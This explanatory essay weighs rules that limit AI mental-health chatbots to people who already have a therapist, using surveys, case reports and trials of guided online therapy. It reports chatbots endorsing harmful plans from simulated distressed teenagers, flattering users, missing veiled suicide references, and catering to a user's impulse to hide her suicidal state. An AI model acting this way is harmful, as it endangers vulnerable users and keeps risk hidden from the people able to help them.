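# Restricting AI to people who already have a human professional

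## What does it mean to tie AI access to an existing professional?

Some developers, regulators and legislators want to reserve sensitive uses of artificial intelligence for people who already have a human professional. They mostly mean conversation that resembles psychotherapy, where the professional is a therapist or a doctor. In other fields, the professional might be a lawyer or anyone else who is licensed or formally accountable for their advice. The restriction has no settled name, but *tethered access* is a convenient term for a rule that a person may use an AI system only while a professional is responsible for that person's care or case. Using a consumer app without such a professional is untethered access.

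Suppose Ruth and Karim both have depression and score 14 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, a symptom questionnaire, which puts them at the top of the moderate range. Ruth sees a therapist for an hour every two weeks. Between sessions, she can use an AI coach that her therapist's company provides to its clients. Karim has no therapist, so under a tether he cannot use the coach. He can still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which are general-purpose chatbots not sold as treatment. Emotional support was already among the most common uses of such chatbots in 2025, according to the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025).

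The coach and the chatbots both run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Because it composes each reply afresh, nobody can check everything it might tell Ruth beforehand, as a psychologist can with a self-help workbook. Much of the case for keeping a person nearby rests on this. Ruth's coach borrows exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment. The patient learns to spot the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going, checks the thoughts against the evidence and tries behaving differently. Patients usually have homework between sessions, and a coach might help with it.

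### Neighbouring rules that are not tethers

A ban also takes the tool away from Ruth. Illinois passed a law in 2025 against AI in "therapeutic communication" with clients, which is nearly the opposite of tying AI access to a professional. The R Street Institute's *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So* points out that a psychologist there may not supervise a chatbot exercise, while a life coach with no mental health licence may run one.

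A disclaimer informs users without restricting their access. The makers of Woebot, a mental health chatbot that engaged more than 1.5 million people, repeatedly warned users that it was not a crisis service and that no human would be reading their messages in real time. Its founder, Alison Darcy, describes this in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, a collection of experts' answers to policy questions. The warning was honest, but a tether would forbid the situation it described.

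A tether gives someone access to the AI only while they have a human professional, which distinguishes it from an age check or a one-time identity check. An adult in the middle of a psychotic episode passes an age check. A one-time identity check can establish who Karim is, or even that he had a therapist on the day he signed up, but not whether he still has one months later. An awkward consequence of the tether is that if Ruth stops therapy because she has lost her insurance, she loses the AI coach in the same week.

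### Five forms, at 2 a.m. on a Sunday

How much it protects people to tie AI access to a professional depends on what that professional can see and do, including in the middle of the night. Darcy reports in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection that at Virtua Health, a New Jersey health system that tried the chatbot Woebot, more than three-quarters of patients' encounters with it happened outside clinic hours.

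In the loosest arrangement, the therapist recommends a tool. The American Psychological Association asks clinicians to raise chatbot use with their patients, agree on boundaries and check in regularly about any guidance the software has given. In *AI assisted therapy*, the psychiatrist Sabet-Sharghi (2026) likewise wants regular in-person review of patients' AI work. If Ruth talks to the tool at 2 a.m., her therapist doesn't know and can't intervene, though he may hear her version of the conversation ten days later. A recommendation doesn't strictly tie access to a professional unless the supplier turns away people without a recommendation, because otherwise Karim can download the same app.

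A doctor may instead *prescribe* the tool once. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, asked its outside advisers to consider such a case. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) describes a doctor prescribing a language-model therapy device to a depressed patient who has repeatedly refused therapy. The hypothetical device is for adults "not currently engaged in therapy". This requirement would admit Karim, if he has a doctor, and exclude Ruth, so two rules that both require a professional can admit opposite groups of people.

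According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers wanted a full clinical evaluation before the prescription, a plan agreed with the patient in case symptoms got worse, and a way for the prescriber to see how the patient was using the device. If symptoms get worse at 2 a.m., the prescriber knows what the evaluation showed some weeks earlier, but any help at that hour comes from the plan or from a single-tap button for reaching emergency services or other support, which the advisers suggested developers consider.

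In a still tighter arrangement, the therapist *can read the conversations and switch the tool off*. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a coach run this way by Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists. If a second language model detects serious danger, the software pauses the chat, displays the number of the 988 crisis line and notifies the therapist. The paper, most of whose authors work for the company, gives no deadline for the therapist to respond. If Ruth's chat sets off an alert at 2 a.m., her therapist will have the alert and a transcript but will probably be asleep. Lynn Whalen, a social worker quoted by Grow Therapy (2026), tells clients not to go to the coach when they feel unsafe.

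A professional *approves each output* in what engineers call a human-in-the-loop system. (If software watches every conversation and people review only flagged and sampled ones, the human is *on* the loop.) Few products require this approval. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health, for which a physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes. If the patient has already read the reply, the rating can only serve as a correction. A system that held each message until it was approved would need somebody on shift at 2 a.m., almost certainly not Ruth's own therapist. The reviewer could catch a dangerous sentence and telephone her, but would be a stranger with a queue of other messages to review.

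Finally, the professional may have to be *present in real time*. Ruth rehearses a difficult phone call with the chatbot while her therapist watches, and he can stop it at any point. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday there is no session, so she can't use the coach and, like Karim, has only a general-purpose chatbot on her phone.

### What the professional is there to do

"Oversight" covers at least six jobs, and a tether that does one of them well may not do another at all.

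One role of the professional is to select suitable users. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, calls this clinical gatekeeping, in which a professional vets whether a tool suits a particular person and task. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, would restrict use among people with psychotic disorders and those at risk of suicide. The professional can also supply history that a patient would not think to type in, such as an earlier manic episode. Keeping the patient engaged is another role, and may require no more than asking whether she did an exercise. The professional also watches for signs of deterioration over time, such as rising PHQ-9 scores, missed appointments and a flatter voice. In a crisis, the professional has to reach the patient or send someone who can.

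The professional's last job is to answer legally for the result, which the professions are less eager to do. The American Psychiatric Association's *Comments on Docket No. FDA–2025–N–2338* (2025) ask the FDA to shift liability from clinicians and health systems to developers. This is arguably fair, since a therapist cannot inspect the model. But a clinician who grants access without being liable for the harm has less reason to read the transcripts.

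The table matches the jobs to the forms. Its bottom row is the least certain, because it depends on local law.

| Job | Recommends | Prescribes once | Can read and switch off | Approves each output | Present in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select suitable users | Yes, but others can get in | Yes, on one day | Yes, and can reverse it | Yes | Yes |
| Supply history | Through the patient | At the start, if the software accepts it | If the software accepts it | By correcting replies, if the reviewer has the record | Yes |
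| Keep the user engaged | At appointments | Little | At appointments, with the transcript to hand | Little, and delay may put users off | Yes, in the session |
| Notice deterioration | At the next appointment | Only if usage data come back | Once the therapist reads the alert or the chat | Within a conversation; slow trends are harder | Yes, in the session |
| Act in a crisis | No | Through a plan made beforehand | Once the therapist sees the alert | While somebody is on shift | Yes, in the session |
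| Answer legally | For the recommendation | For the decision to prescribe | Unclear for chats nobody read | For each reply | For the session |

Requiring closer involvement from the professional does not help with every job. A professional who is present live can do almost all of the jobs during a one-hour session, but none of them in the 335 hours that follow. The jobs also differ in whether they need a professional who *already* knows the patient. Supplying history and noticing slow change do. Crisis response at 2 a.m. needs a person who is awake, and a staffed night service could provide that for Karim as well as for Ruth. Concern about suicide is therefore a reason to require human backup, but not obviously a reason to require an existing therapist.

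### Who wants a tether, and who objects

The American Psychological Association takes the mildest version of this position in an advisory for the public and clinicians, which does not restrict anyone's access. It accepts chatbots and wellness apps as a possible supplement to "an ongoing therapeutic relationship" but not as a replacement for one, mostly because of concerns about competence. The association finds no consensus in the literature that these products can recognise the limits of their knowledge, understand a user's history, read non-verbal cues or assess clinical risk. It also acknowledges that people turn to them because care is scarce, expensive or shameful to seek, and that they may be the only private outlet for some young people.

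Other proposals give the professional a formal role. *Public Health Risk Management, Policy, and Ethical Imperatives* proposes that digital health regulations require a licensed professional to oversee or review every AI interaction about mental health. *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare* makes the human in the loop a non-negotiable default, with the clinician keeping authority over every clinical decision. Scult and colleagues also want clinicians in charge, but argue against requiring them to approve every output because people are bad at watching for rare errors. Their employer, Grow Therapy (2026), holds that AI is safest inside a care network with a licensed provider "in the driver's seat". Grow Therapy sells access to such a network, so it has a commercial interest in this view, though the view may still be correct.

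Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025) reports that Bob Morgan, an Illinois state representative, began drafting the law after social workers told him about therapy bots giving dangerous advice, including one that encouraged a person with an addiction to take more drugs. The state's press release, quoted in MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025), spoke of protecting both patients and the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers.

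Critics focused on that motive. Greg Beato, a writer on AI quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason, says the law plainly protects the mental health establishment, and doubts that it serves people who are stuck on waiting lists or never seek treatment because of the cost. His objection applies to a tether at least as strongly as to a ban, since a tether helps Ruth but does nothing for Karim. The R Street Institute opposes the Illinois and Nevada bans for a different reason. It wants professionals to supervise the use of AI tools, and the bans drive them away from tools that people will use anyway. Holly Dubois, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, also wants a trained human involved, though less often than many assume is needed. She warns that limiting access could hold back treatment for people with serious mental illness, whom the health system already serves badly.

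Contributors to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection disagree about how long a restriction should last. Kleinman writes that a human must always be in the loop. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built and tested the therapy chatbot Therabot, says one is needed for now, because no generative AI is ready to work alone in mental health care, and calls cost the main drawback of that oversight. The law professor Hank Greely puts the burden of proof on AI's promoters, but would not require a human in direct use if they could show that care without one was at least as good.

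### What would count as proof

Greely's condition requires a way to tell whether a tool works. Darcy reports in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection that Woebot users at Virtua Health dropped a full category of depression severity on the PHQ-9 in eight weeks. Darcy gives no comparison group, and people tend to start using such a tool when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning the treatment at random. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike in other respects, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment.

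A trial's result depends heavily on what the control group gets. A waitlist control group gets no treatment at first and the same treatment later. People who know they are waiting lack the attention and hope that come with starting something, so this comparison tends to make the treatment look better than it is. The FDA's advisers doubted that waitlists were ideal here. Psychiatric trials also show strong placebo responses, which the FDA says is why developers typically test against another active treatment or a sham, an app that matches the real one except for the therapeutic part.

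Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

effect size = (control average − treatment average) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the control group ends at 12 on the PHQ-9 and the chatbot group at 9.5, with a standard deviation of 5. The effect size is 2.5 ÷ 5 = 0.5. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 moderate and 0.2 small. Because the effect size compares group averages, it can look good even if one participant in several hundred gets much worse, so it is a poor guide to how well the chatbot handles crises.

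A good result against a waitlist also doesn't show whether the professional mattered. The FDA's advisers thought trials might need to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. To test a rule that ties access to a professional, a trial would give people like Karim the same coach and give half of them a professional as well. It would also need a third group without the coach, free to use whatever chatbot they already have, because that would be Karim's situation under the rule.

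## What harm is the professional meant to prevent?

Many people are in Karim's position, with a chatbot and no therapist. KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, polled a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. The share was 30% among uninsured adults and 14% among insured ones. But many people in Ruth's position use the same chatbots while seeing a professional, as they would under a tether, so their experience is some evidence of how much the professional protects them.

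### How many users also have a therapist

Estimates of use vary widely with the question asked. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Dolan's *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports a figure of 2.7% from a University of Oxford survey of 24,132 students in England. The Oxford team ran its survey earlier, in the first half of 2025, and mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. It also asked about mental health support, and a teenager who told ChatGPT about a horrible day may not count that as mental health support. Dolan notes that published estimates range from 3% to 70% of AI users.

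Distress seems to make people more likely to turn to AI for support. Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have sought emotional support or similar help from it, compared with almost half of those in severe distress (Gawel, 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*).

The overlap with professional care is harder to measure, because most surveys don't ask whether the person has a professional now. *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* (Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 499 US adults who had an ongoing mental health condition and had used a language model. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults under 50. Both recruited people through commercial online platforms, so their percentages describe the respondents rather than the country.

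| Survey | Who used AI for mental health | Professional contact among those users |
|---|---|---|
| Rousmaniere and colleagues | 49% of adults with an ongoing condition | 87% had experience of human therapy |
| Ueda | 35% of adults aged 18–49, at least weekly | 27% were seeing a professional; 53% had in the past |
| KFF | 16% of adults, in the past year | 42% followed up with a mental health professional |
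| Oxford team | 2.7% of students, in the past year | 46% had used formal health or social care |

Only Ueda's question comes close to the condition a tether would set, and about a quarter of the weekly users would meet it. Her figures also suggest that having a therapist doesn't keep people away from chatbots. Among respondents currently seeing a professional, 43% used AI every week for their mental health, compared with 24% of those who had never seen one. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern among young people in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, the journal article behind RAND's figures. Those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for it. People who feel worse probably look for both kinds of help.

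OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the 0.15% share hadn't changed, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. The estimates include everyone who shows the signs, whether ChatGPT helped them, harmed them or made no difference.

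### What goes wrong when researchers test chatbots

A chatbot can fail a suicidal person by missing the danger, or by noticing it and doing too little. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of eleven studies, describes a test in which people simulating users at risk of suicide tried 29 commercial chatbot agents. None of the agents met the criteria for an adequate response, and the testers rated about half of them marginal and the rest inadequate. The review also found that chatbots' risk assessments matched experts' fairly well when the risk was very low or very high, but that several families of models could not distinguish the levels in between. Someone who thinks about dying most days but has no plan is at one of those middle levels, where a professional's knowledge of the person's history would help most.

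Chatbots can also endorse harmful plans. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to endorse two harmful proposals from each. The chatbots did so in 19 of 60 cases by Clark's count, though his breakdown by product adds up to 20. Nine of the ten supported a depressed 15-year-old girl's wish to spend a month in her bedroom talking only to her AI friends. Three approved of a 14-year-old boy going on a date with a 24-year-old teacher. None approved of cocaine use, and all ten responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide. But when the girl spoke of crossing over to join her AI friends "in eternity", three supported her, apparently without detecting the reference to suicide.

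ChatGPT and Gemini, which Clark told to act as therapists, endorsed one proposal each. Nomi, a companion bot, endorsed five. Earkick's Panda, a purpose-built therapy app, endorsed three, so even a product sold as mental health support could endorse them. Clark doesn't say which model versions he tested. He praised the bots for being supportive and pressed them to take a clear stance, so the endorsement rate of about one in three reflects chats with a determined teenager rather than average chats.

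One of Clark's cases comes closer to testing whether bots will agree with a distorted belief. A 16-year-old boy with bipolar disorder, who was barely sleeping and had secretly stopped his medication, wanted to leave school because he believed God had commanded him to start a street mission. Four of the ten bots endorsed the plan, although Clark had described the symptoms to them. OpenAI ran a larger test, with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. Its automated graders found that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 27% of them, and the October version in 92%.

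Dependence is harder to test for, because it grows over weeks and a test conversation lasts half an hour. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Ueda classed 5.5% of her respondents as heavy users, which included, for example, people who used AI for mental health every day, or for at least an hour on three or four days a week. People who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users. About half of the heavy users who had ever had a counsellor said they had seen one less often since they started using AI. Ueda surveyed people only once, so her results can't show whether they cut back on counselling because of the chatbot or turned to it after counselling had ended for some other reason.

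Newer models do better on OpenAI's own tests. Clinicians compared the October 2025 version of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on hard conversations, and judged that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm, 39% fewer about psychosis and other severe symptoms, and 42% fewer where a user was becoming emotionally reliant. However, OpenAI defined what counted as a desirable answer, and its clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A 52% reduction also leaves nearly half of the undesirable answers. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and since one product went from 27% to 92% on a test within about ten weeks, the older results are a poor guide to what Karim would find on his phone today.

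### Having a professional and being visible to one

Sophie Rottenberg had a therapist, but she also confided in ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry. Her family learned this months after she died by suicide in February 2025, at 29. Her mother, Laura Reiley, writes in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025) that Harry said many of the right things. It recommended professional support and possibly medication, suggested a list of emergency contacts, and advised Sophie to limit her access to things she might use to harm herself. But Reiley accuses the chatbot of catering to Sophie's impulse "to hide the worst" and to seem to be doing better than she was, though she does not say it killed her daughter.

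Sophie's human therapist "had no idea that she was suicidal", Reiley told NPR in an interview carried by MPR News (2026). Her parents and her closest friend did not know either. But the information was in her conversations with ChatGPT. The record of them runs to nearly 1,800 pages, according to Connecticut Public (2026), which carries the same reporting. The chatbot suggested that she seek help but alerted nobody, according to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster.

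Sophie met the condition of a tether because she had a therapist. A rule that required only this would have let her in, and the therapist would have known no more than before. Advice to seek professional help also does little for someone who is already hiding the worst from a professional. Nobody who could have acted could see what Sophie was typing. A rule can provide either a professional or that visibility without providing the other.

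Sophie's silence about the chatbot was not unusual. In RAND's survey, 63% of the young people who used chatbots for mental health advice had told no one. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* covers 73 first-year psychology students in Belgium who had used them this way. Of these, 21 were in treatment and 21 had been in the past, and 35 of these 42 had not told their therapist or counsellor. Some of the former patients may have discovered chatbots after therapy ended, when they no longer had a therapist to tell. But the 35 must include at least 14 students still in treatment, since there were only 21 former patients.

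Therapists do hear about some of their patients' AI use. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that more than three-quarters of 1,242 US psychologists surveyed in April 2026 said that patients discuss AI in therapy. Many patients may still not mention it, since a psychologist with forty patients could say this if only one of them did.

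How much harm a professional could prevent, if they know the client is using a chatbot, depends on the failure. Fortnightly sessions, for example, come too late to stop a chatbot from endorsing a bad plan.

Choosing who gets access looks more promising, at least in theory. In Clark's story, the manic boy's psychiatrist already thought he was manic and could have refused him a tethered coach, but he would still have had ChatGPT. The depressed girl had dropped out of therapy, so the tethering rule would have automatically excluded her from using the coach. That might have spared her some bad advice, or left her with the companion bots, which did worst in Clark's test.

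A professional has the best chance of helping with dependence and delusions, because these usually develop slowly enough for someone to notice. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% said that patients were becoming dependent on one and 15% said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. Having a psychologist didn't stop these patients' problems from starting, but it did mean that someone noticed and perhaps stepped in before they got worse. These are percentages of psychologists, not patients, and one affected patient was enough for a psychologist to be counted. Only 6.3% completed the survey, and psychologists who had seen such problems may have been more likely to respond.

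In Ueda's data, 26% of AI users currently in counselling said they now saw their professional more often, and 16% said less often. Among AI users whose counselling was in the past, 35% said less often. The difference may reflect a protective effect of current counselling, but it would appear even if therapists made no difference, because anyone who gave up therapy for a chatbot is in the second group by definition.

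Lawsuits add little on this point because they concern what a company built, not whether a clinician could have changed the outcome. The family of Adam Raine, who died at 16, has brought a wrongful-death suit alleging that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", according to Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026). Ueda cites a 2025 Associated Press report of seven suits claiming that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or delusions.

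People other than a professional could also be alerted when a user is in danger. Reiley told RTÉ that she wants chatbots to alert the authorities when someone says they plan to end their life. In February 2026 OpenAI said that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact. Both ideas would reach Karim as well as Ruth. But people may say less if a chatbot can alert others, just as they may if a therapist reads their transcripts. Of the people in KFF's poll who had used AI for any kind of health advice, 36% said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts from her therapist might well hide them from a chatbot that reports to him, and use one that doesn't to talk about them.

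### Reported benefits and missing denominators

Most users say chatbots help. In the survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues, 63% of those who used language models for support said their mental health had improved. One wrote that they had wanted to die and that the model's encouragement pulled them back. Another wrote that after a death in the family they couldn't reach anyone in the middle of the night, and the chatbot helped them get through it until they could talk to a person. *Large language models as mental health resources* (2026), the journal version of the survey, reports that 38% found the models more beneficial than traditional therapy. In KFF's poll, 85% of people who had used AI for mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers.

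Young people's views are more mixed. RAND found that 92% of young users rated the advice somewhat or very helpful, but its researchers caution that the high rating may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. Among the English students, 56% called the support helpful and 13% unhelpful, and 63% of chatbot users wanted more support than they had.

These reports don't measure whether anyone got better, which would take a trial. Surveys also can't reach people who died, and they tend to miss people who stopped using a chatbot because they found it useless. But dismissing the reports would be a mistake. If chatbots help most of the people who rely on them, a rule that takes chatbots away also does harm, and that harm will never appear in a lawsuit.

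Weighing the two requires a rate of harm, meaning the number of people harmed divided by the number exposed. Nobody has a good figure for either. Rousmaniere and colleagues report that 9% of users, about 22 out of 243, had met a harmful or inappropriate reply. Most of their complaints were that the reply was wrong, dismissive or insensitive. Four said that the model had encouraged harmful behaviour. The researchers give this as less than 1%, which is the share of all 499 respondents, but it is 1.6% of those who had used a model for support. OpenAI's October model also fell short in 9% of cases on the company's suicide and self-harm test, but the company chose the test conversations for being difficult, so the two 9% figures are not comparable.

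Even an exact count of deaths among ChatGPT's 900 million users would need a comparison group, because some of those people would die by suicide in any week without the product. For a tether, it would be useful to compare patients whose therapists can see the conversations with similar patients whose therapists can't, but none of these surveys includes that comparison.

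## Does adding human support improve digital treatment?

In trials of older digital treatments, researchers give two groups the same online programme but give only one group a person to help with it. Comparing the groups shows how much the person adds, which the chatbot surveys can't show. Most of these programmes teach cognitive behavioural therapy through lessons that psychologists wrote beforehand, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot that composes its own replies.

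### What a supporter does each week

If Karim enrolled in such a programme, he would work through roughly one lesson a week, whenever it suited him. Käll, Biliunaite and Andersson (2024), in *Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for affective disorders, anxiety disorders and somatic conditions*, describe a version with no input from a therapist as pure self-help. Researchers usually call this *unguided* treatment. In *guided* treatment, a supporter gives him feedback and encouragement, typically every week. (A therapist can also combine a programme with face-to-face sessions, which is blended care.)

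The supporter's workload varies widely. *Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Depressive Disorders* (Krämer, Köhne-Volland and colleagues, 2022) tested Selfapy, a 12-week German programme for depression. Psychotherapists in training telephoned the guided participants for 25 to 30 minutes a week to talk through the exercises, a total of five to six hours per participant. In *Guided versus unguided internet-administered emotional awareness and expression therapy* (2026), a trial for people with persistent physical symptoms, therapists instead sent each patient about 16 written messages, averaging 244 words. The coach had much less to do in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of a 7-week minimal guided and unguided cognitive behavioral therapy-based stress-management APP for students* (2025), offering support only through a chat. Of the students with a coach, 60.5% used the chat at least once,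 mostly for organisational or technical questions.

Unguided participants sometimes have human contact too. In the Selfapy trial, they could ask in a chat how to use the course, and staff contacted them if there were concerns about their safety. All participants also had a diagnostic interview by telephone before the trial began.

### How much difference the supporter makes

The most detailed analysis for depression is Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues' *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (2021). They obtained individual records for 9,751 participants in 39 randomised trials and could analyse 8,107 of them. At the end of treatment, which lasted nine weeks on average, people in guided programmes scored 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 than people in unguided ones (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.4). This is a small difference on a scale that runs to 27. Individual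 scores in these groups had a standard deviation of five to six points, so the effect size is roughly 0.15.

Only five of the trials randomised people between a guided and an unguided version. The others compared one version with a control group, and Karyotaki and colleagues combined both kinds of trial in a network meta-analysis. Guided programmes beat waitlists by 3.3 points and unguided programmes beat them by 2.5, which suggests that guidance adds 0.8 points. This assumes that the two sets of trials enrolled similar people, which randomisation within each trial can't guarantee. The direct comparisons alone gave an estimate of 0.6 points in favour of guidance, with an interval from 1.6 points in favour to 0.3 against.

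The gap looks bigger when measured by the share of people whose symptoms at least halved, which was 48% with guidance and 37% without. If guidance caused the whole gap, about one in nine people who had it would have improved this much because of it.

How much of the benefit comes from the software alone depends on the comparison group. Unguided programmes had about three-quarters of the benefit of guided programmes when both were compared with a waitlist, but only about half when both were compared with usual care (0.9 points versus 1.7). *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2021) pooled 34 trials of unguided treatment for depression and found a small benefit over controls, with an effect size of 0.31, or 0.22 after corrections for biased and missing studies.

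Averages conceal the most useful result in Karyotaki and colleagues' analysis, which is that guidance matters more for people who start out more depressed. They calculated the expected results for four fictitious patients:

| Starting PHQ-9 | Patient | What guidance adds to the programme | What the unguided programme adds to usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Unemployed woman of 35, no partner | 2.2 points better | 1.1 points better |
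| 14 | Employed woman of 41, no partner | 0.9 better | 0.9 better |
| 10 | Employed man of 55, with a partner | 0.2 better | 1.1 better |
| 8 | Man of 65, with a partner | 0.2 worse | 1.2 better |

The figures for guidance in the bottom two rows are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The programme itself helps all four patients by about the same amount, but the benefit of adding a supporter rises steeply with severity. Ruth and Karim both start at 14, like the second patient. At that level, someone using the programme alone could expect to finish about one point lower than with usual care, and a supporter might lower the score by one more point.

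Requiring a professional could therefore benefit severely depressed people more than mildly depressed ones. But even the patient who starts with a score of 25 does better with the unguided programme than with usual care, so denying her the programme because she has no supporter would probably leave her worse off.

The advantage of guidance also fades. Six months after people entered the trials, the estimated difference between the guided and unguided versions was 0.1 points, and at 12 months it was zero, although only eight trials contributed data at each time. At six months, both versions were still about one point ahead of usual care. People without a supporter may have improved more slowly, or those still unwell may have found other help. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Group-Blended and Individual-Unguided Online Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy* (2025) describes a similar pattern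 among people with cancer. The supported version reduced distress by the end of treatment, and by follow-up both versions had helped. That trial is harder to interpret because the supported participants were also part of a group.

### Trials that compared the two versions directly

Trials that randomise people to guided or unguided versions have disagreed. The review *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services* (2021) covers several of them. In a British trial of 454 patients, Gilbody and colleagues found that guided patients were less depressed at four months but not at 12. Berger and colleagues found no significant difference in a trial of 76 people, even though psychotherapists provided the guidance. *Treatment expectations and depressive symptoms in an internet-based intervention for depression* (2025) re-examines data from a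 later trial of 316 people, in which guidance had a small but statistically significant advantage (effect size 0.15).

Krämer and colleagues' result seems the most damaging to the case for guidance, because their guided participants received five or six hours of a trainee therapist's time. Among 401 people, the guided version of Selfapy beat the control group by 1.63 standard deviations and the unguided version beat it by 1.47. The difference of about 0.16 was not statistically significant, but it was almost exactly what Karyotaki and colleagues' average would predict. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs around 700 people in each group for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.15, and Krämer and colleagues had about 150. So their trial suggests that this much guidance added very little improvement, but it doesn't show that guidance is useless.

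Evidence from other conditions is mostly similar. *Self-Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* (2025) combined 12 direct comparisons from ten trials and found an effect size of 0.26 in favour of guidance, with little sign that results differed between trials. In one meta-analysis in Käll and colleagues' review, on depressive symptoms in people with cancer, guided programmes had an effect size of 0.36 against controls and unguided programmes had 0.14. In another, on anxiety in people with chronic illnesses, the figures were 0.57 and 0.54. The guided and unguided figures in each meta-analysis come from separate sets of trials, so they are weaker evidence than the direct comparisons for eating disorders.

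In *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry* (2025), the guided and unguided versions of the programme both had large effects on anxiety compared with a waitlist. Only the guided version also produced significant improvements in sleep and depressive symptoms. This hints that guidance has broader benefits, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't prove that the groups differ.

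### Why people finish more of a guided programme

Human support seems to have a larger effect on how much of the programme people complete than on how well they feel afterwards. In the trials that Karyotaki and colleagues analysed, people with guidance completed 76% of their sessions on average, while people without it completed 54%.

In 2011 David Mohr and colleagues proposed that people stick with a programme because they expect to account for what they have done to someone they trust and who wishes them well, which they called *supportive accountability*. If Karim knows that a coach will phone on Friday to ask about his exercise, he has a reason to do it before then. Leung, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Nonclinician Guidance on Effectiveness and Process Outcomes*, likewise suggest that coaches improve adherence through assistance, support and scheduled contacts, none of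 which requires them to provide therapy.

Several findings fit the idea that support works through accountability. Van Ballegooijen, Cuijpers and colleagues (2014), in *Adherence to Internet-Based and Face-to-Face Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression*, cite an earlier review of computerised programmes in which 72% of people finished with a therapist's support, 65% with purely administrative support and 26% with no support. Replacing the therapist with an administrator made little difference compared with removing support altogether. With the students' stress app, the coach waited for messages, so students had no appointment to prepare for, and those with a coach did no better than those without. Accountability would also explain why the benefit fades, since people no longer expect to answer to someone once the calls stop.

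Other findings fit the accountability theory less well. In the trial for persistent physical symptoms, guided patients handed in 7.5 homework assignments on average and unguided patients 6.8, a difference that could easily be chance, even though therapists sent the guided patients many messages. Accountability is also a weaker explanation of why people get better than of why they finish a programme, because doing more of a programme doesn't always lead to more improvement. The 2021 review of self-directed methods describes a trial by Christensen and colleagues for generalised anxiety disorder, in which telephone or email guidance raised completion rates without improving anxiety at six or 12 months. Part of the link between adherence and improvement may exist because people who start to feel better have more reason to continue.

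Van Ballegooijen and colleagues found that, even with guidance, people were less likely to finish a course of online treatment (65%) than face-to-face therapy (85%), although the online courses were much shorter. Both groups completed a similar share of their sessions (81% online and 84% face-to-face).

### Do more people get worse without a supporter?

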